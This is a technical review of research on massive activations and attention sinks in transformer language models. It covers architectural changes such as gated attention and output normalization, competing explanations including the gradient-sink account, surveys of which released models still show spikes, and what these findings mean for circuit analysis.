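Researchers have trained language models with few or no massive activations, usually without making their predictions worse. Some of these models also lack attention sinks, while others still have them. This difference matters for circuit analysis because heads that attend to a sink can write a nearly constant vector into every token, even if removing massive activations should prevent one direction from dominating an SAE's training data. The experiments also help to explain why ordinary training produces massive activations.

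### An extra key and value for every head

Sun and colleagues suspected in 2024 that models develop massive activations because attention needs a constant bias and the standard design has no place for one. To test this, they gave every head a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$ that belong to no token:

$$\mathrm{Attention}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\;\,k']}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}.$$

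Adding an extra key and value to each attention head gives every token an entry to attend to that does not depend on the residual stream, so the entry can serve as the head's sink. Sun and colleagues trained three GPT-2 models on about two billion tokens each: an ordinary one, one with a learned sink token at the start of every text, and one with the extra keys and values. All three reached the same validation loss of 3.04 (which the paper labels perplexity). Only the model with extra keys and values had no massive activations. Most of its attention went to the extra entries, even in the first layer.

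The learned sink token probably failed because heads compute its key from its residual stream, as they do for any other token. The model still has to make that residual stream distinctive to give the token a distinctive key.

Three simpler changes also failed to remove the massive activations:

- Setting $k'$ and $v'$ to zero, which lets a head assign attention to nothing.
- Adding a learned constant vector to each head's output.
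- Adding one learned coordinate to the queries and keys.

The first change should have worked if heads needed only a way to attend to nothing, and the second if they needed only a constant output. The successful version lets each token control how much of a learned constant it receives. Testing a learned key with a zero value would have shown whether the constant itself matters, but Sun and colleagues did not report that variant. They also used only a small GPT-2, which can function without its massive activations anyway.

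### Changing one part of a seven-billion-parameter model

Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked at a more realistic scale, training Llama-style models with seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They changed one part of the design or training at a time. The table shows some of the results.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
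| Normalize each block's output as well | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, but normalize only queries and keys at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Input-dependent gate for each coordinate | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| One input-dependent gate shared by all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed gate for each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
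| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| No training loss on the first thousand or so positions | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The paper gives one result per setting, so small differences may be noise. It also omits the median activations, so it is unclear whether peaks of 153 to 520 still count as massive by the usual definition.

Normalizing a block's output limits how large a value the block can write in one step. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, RMSNorm keeps every output value below 64 times its learned scale. A single block would therefore need a learned scale of about 60 to write a value of 3,800.

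This limit can fail in practice. Google's Gemma 3 models also normalize block outputs, yet Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, measured a peak activation of 696,320 in the 27-billion-parameter version, the highest of all the models they tested. Large learned scales, or many blocks adding to the same coordinate, could produce such a value. Output normalization worked in one controlled experiment, but an analyst cannot assume that a model with this design has small activations.

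DynamicTanh removes a reason for a model to have spikes. It passes each coordinate separately through a tanh, an S-shaped function with a limited range. Because the coordinates share no divisor, a spike leaves the others unchanged and cannot make different tokens look alike as it does under RMSNorm. The model still formed sinks on the first token, in more heads than before.

However, DynamicTanh would not make direct logit attribution exact. If it also replaces the final normalization, an analyst can no longer split the output into a sum of contributions, because tanh is nonlinear.

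The feed-forward block mattered less than studies of pretrained Llama models might suggest, and models formed spikes without SwiGLU. Activations still peaked at 3,369 when a GELU block replaced SwiGLU. They peaked at 688 in a model with single linear layers in place of the feed-forward blocks and at 637 in a model with only attention blocks. In the last two models, the values built up over several layers, whereas SwiGLU makes it easy to write a spike in one step.

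As head size grew from 8 to 128 dimensions, the share of heads with a sink rose from 4.1% to 46.0% and the largest activation rose from 291 to 3,818. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain that a larger head has more room to separate the sink's key from ordinary keys. The models with small heads also had less total attention capacity. When the researchers compensated by using 512 heads of 8 dimensions, 11.0% of heads had a sink, the largest activation was 1,205 and perplexity was 10.7, which makes small heads an inefficient way to reduce spikes.

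Some training settings changed the size of the spikes without making sinks more common. Without weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, the largest activation rose to 12,275, while the share of heads with a sink fell to 33.8%.

### Gates that let a head stay quiet

Gated attention multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's hidden state $h_t$:

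$$o_t=\sigma(W_g h_t)\odot\sum_{i\le t}p_i^t\,v_i,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $W_g$ a learned matrix. If the gate is 0.02, the head writes almost nothing, wherever its attention goes. It no longer needs a sink to stay quiet.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) found that such gates greatly reduced both attention to the first token and massive activations. According to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The 7B experiments gave a similar result and showed that the gate has to respond to the context. Gates that depended only on the token's position or its original embedding left sinks in 41.1% and 31.1% of heads, with peaks of 1,755 and 1,966, respectively.

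Removing attention sinks also requires a separate gate for each head. In the 2025 paper, sharing gate values across heads reduced massive activations but not attention to the first token. Gating only the value vectors had the same effect. In the 7B runs, one shared gate cut the peak activation to 316 but left sinks in 31.2% of heads.

Gates replace one difficulty for circuit analysis with a milder one. To explain why a head contributed, an analyst now has to trace the gate's input as well as the queries, keys and values. The gated outputs still add up in the residual stream, so direct logit attribution can treat each head as before.

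### A protected channel for the answer

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The paper tests the idea that spikes arise because a single residual stream has to serve as both working memory and final answer. Vemula split the stream into two parts. Blocks can write to and erase from a scratch stream $D$, while a protected stream $C$ only accumulates:

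$$C_\ell=C_{\ell-1}+c_\ell\,P(D_\ell).$$

Here $c_\ell$ is a gate between 0 and 1, and $P$ is a learned map. By the end of training, the model computes its prediction from $C$ alone. If the conflict between the two roles caused the outliers, $C$ should not have had any.

Vemula trained models with 160 million and 290 million parameters. To measure outliers, the paper divides the largest coordinate's average magnitude by that of the median coordinate. It also reports how large the most prominent coordinate is at the first token relative to its average over all tokens. These are the results for the larger models:

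| Model and stream | Largest coordinate relative to median | First token relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Protected stream, stronger sparsity penalty | 6.3 | 4.69 |
| Scratch stream | 17.8 | 2.63 |

The protected stream had an outlier concentrated at the first token. Penalizing frequent writes to this stream made the outlier more concentrated there. Vemula concludes that the model needs this feature and rebuilds it wherever it reads out its answer.

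That conclusion is too strong for this experiment. The protected stream receives copies of the scratch stream through $P$, which starts as the identity, and the outlier is in coordinate 22 of both streams, so the model may have copied it. The outliers are also small, and the main one in the ordinary model was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, which makes it closer to an outlier feature than to a massive activation. There was only one training run per setting.

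The experiment counts against one explanation, the conflict between working memory and answer. It provides little evidence about the roles of softmax and normalization, because the new design kept both. The model with normalized queries and keys also had a much smaller outlier, with almost none of it at the first token, and predicted text about as well as the others.

### Three accounts of what massive activations do

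Researchers have proposed that massive activations store a constant bias, help attention heads produce almost no output, or regulate gradients during training. These accounts can all be partly right, because training may produce massive activations for one reason and the finished model may use them for another.

The constant-bias account describes the finished model best, since it explains why replacing the values with their means does no harm. Vision transformers, which process images as patches, provide further support. Some include registers, which are extra learned tokens without image content. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, Sun and colleagues found massive activations only in one register, whereas in the ordinary DINOv2 model they found them at image patches. Replacing all register vectors with their averages at every layer left ImageNet accuracy at 87.0%. The registers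 were supplying constants, and adding them had moved the massive activations without removing them.

Zeroing a spike also changes the normalization divisor, which weakens the evidence from Llama. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* addressed this in small models that mix linear and full attention by holding the divisor at its original value. Deleting the spikes still caused substantial losses, so the spike coordinates seem to matter apart from their effect on the divisor, at least in those models.

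The idea that heads need a way to output almost nothing explains attention sinks better than it explains the size of massive activations. It fits the gating results well, since heads largely stop using sinks once they have another way to do this. However, the zero key and value in GPT-2 also let heads output almost nothing, and the massive activations remained. The models with DynamicTanh or normalized block outputs show that heads can also form sinks without massive activations.

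Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, looked for the cause in backpropagation, which computes how each weight should change during training. It sends gradients backwards along the same attention weights that carried information forwards. If token $t$ gives token $s$ the weight $a_{ts}$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$, then the value vector of token $s$ receives

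$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,g_t.$$

A sink therefore collects gradients from many later tokens. Chen, Lin and Yao measured gradients at the input to attention in models including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens.

A large activation counteracts this concentration. When a gradient passes back through RMSNorm, its length grows by at most a factor of

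$$\frac{\max_k|\gamma_k|}{\rho},$$

where $\gamma_k$ are the learned scales and $\rho$ is the divisor. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, the divisor is about 100 times larger at a spike token than at an ordinary one. The spike lowers this limit by the same factor, roughly enough to offset the extra gradient.

To test the account, Chen, Lin and Yao replaced each value vector $v$ with

$$\hat v=\frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2+C}\,v,$$

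where $C$ is a learned constant. This shrinks short value vectors, which sink tokens usually have, and the gradients that pass through them. In a model with 300 million parameters, the ratio of the first token's gradient to that of other early tokens fell from about 40 to 5.6. The sinks remained, but the first token's activations became much smaller.

Because the change also affected the forward computation, they trained another model of the same size and changed only the gradients. Its massive activations shrank by a similar amount, and many heads kept their sinks. This is the best evidence so far about why training makes the values so large, because the model's forward computation had the same form as an ordinary model's. They ran this control at only one size, although the full method also worked in a one-billion-parameter model.

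The larger model did about as well as an ordinary one on standard tests, and it was better at finding one of several facts hidden in a long text. At 8,192 tokens, its accuracy on that task was 62.0%, compared with 48.3% for the ordinary model.

The gating experiments cannot distinguish between the last two accounts because, as *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* points out, a gate also weakens the gradients that pass back through a sink.

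When Sun, Canziani and colleagues left the early positions out of the training loss in the 7B runs, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 13.0%, but the largest activation rose tenfold. This is hard to reconcile with the gradient account, under which fewer sinks should mean less concentrated gradients and smaller spikes. The share of heads with a sink is only a rough guide to the gradient at the first token, so measuring that gradient directly would be a useful test.

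The same result suggests another use for sinks. Heads with sinks mostly attend to nearby tokens, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that the sink helps these heads ignore distant text when it is not useful. This is less useful in a model trained only on predictions with a long context.

### Which released models still have them

Most open models still have massive activations. Chen, Tian and colleagues tested 24 released models on 5,000 texts and found that 20 met a standard close to the usual definition. The table shows the largest residual stream values they list for eight models. In names such as 30B-A3B, the second number is how many billions of parameters the model uses for each token.

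| Model | Largest value | Meets the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, chat version | 696,320 | yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | yes |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | yes |
| Ling-mini, after 20 trillion tokens | 10,240 | yes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | yes |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | no |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | no |

The count of 20 is slightly uncertain. The survey counts Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B as meeting the definition, but their listed values are only about 59 and 742 times the median, short of the required 1,000. Qwen2.5-1.5B does not meet the definition despite a peak of 7,968, because its median is unusually high at that token. A value that large could still cause problems for an analyst.

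OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a partial remedy: each attention head has a learned number in its softmax denominator, which lets it leave some of its attention unassigned. This design resembles the zero key and value that failed to remove spikes from GPT-2, and activations in gpt-oss-20b still reach 43,008. We can't tell whether the learned number reduced the spikes without comparing the model to an otherwise identical one that lacks it.

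Qwen3.5 is the clearest exception among recent models. Three of every four layers use linear attention, and the fourth uses full attention. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the full-attention layers use the gate from the 2025 gated-attention paper. The survey cannot separate the effect of the gate from the effects of the linear layers or other training changes. In the hybrid-attention study's controlled training runs, adding gates to full-attention layers greatly reduced the spikes, which suggests that the gate plays a large part.

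Small spikes remain in Qwen3.5. The hybrid-attention study measured the largest coordinate at the main sink token in the layers between full-attention layers. In the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B it averaged 19.7, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 at two ordinary tokens. Nvidia's Nemotron-H-8B, which also has few full-attention layers, averaged 244.6 at the sink token and about 21 and 17 at the ordinary ones. A tenfold difference should distort an SAE far less than the differences in Llama do, but it is large enough to check for.

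Removing smaller spikes can still hurt performance. The same researchers zeroed the first token's four largest coordinates before each full-attention layer in six hybrid models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. Keeping the spikes high between those layers raised average accuracy on four retrieval tasks from 35.3% to 37.1%. In these models, ablating activations at the first token can still damage unrelated abilities.

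Neither the survey nor the hybrid-attention study measured Kimi K3, a newer model that also mixes linear and full attention. The Llama and Mistral models used in circuit research will still have massive activations unless someone retrains them.

It is unclear whether anyone has traced a complete circuit in a language model without massive activations. In the closest work, Baroni and colleagues tested attribution methods on GPT-2 models after removing LayerNorm. Removing it also eliminated the unusually long first-token vector in GPT-2 Medium. Suitable released models include OLMo-2-7B, in which Owen and colleagues found no massive activations. A more direct test would be to trace the same behaviour in two models that differ only in whether their attention has gates.
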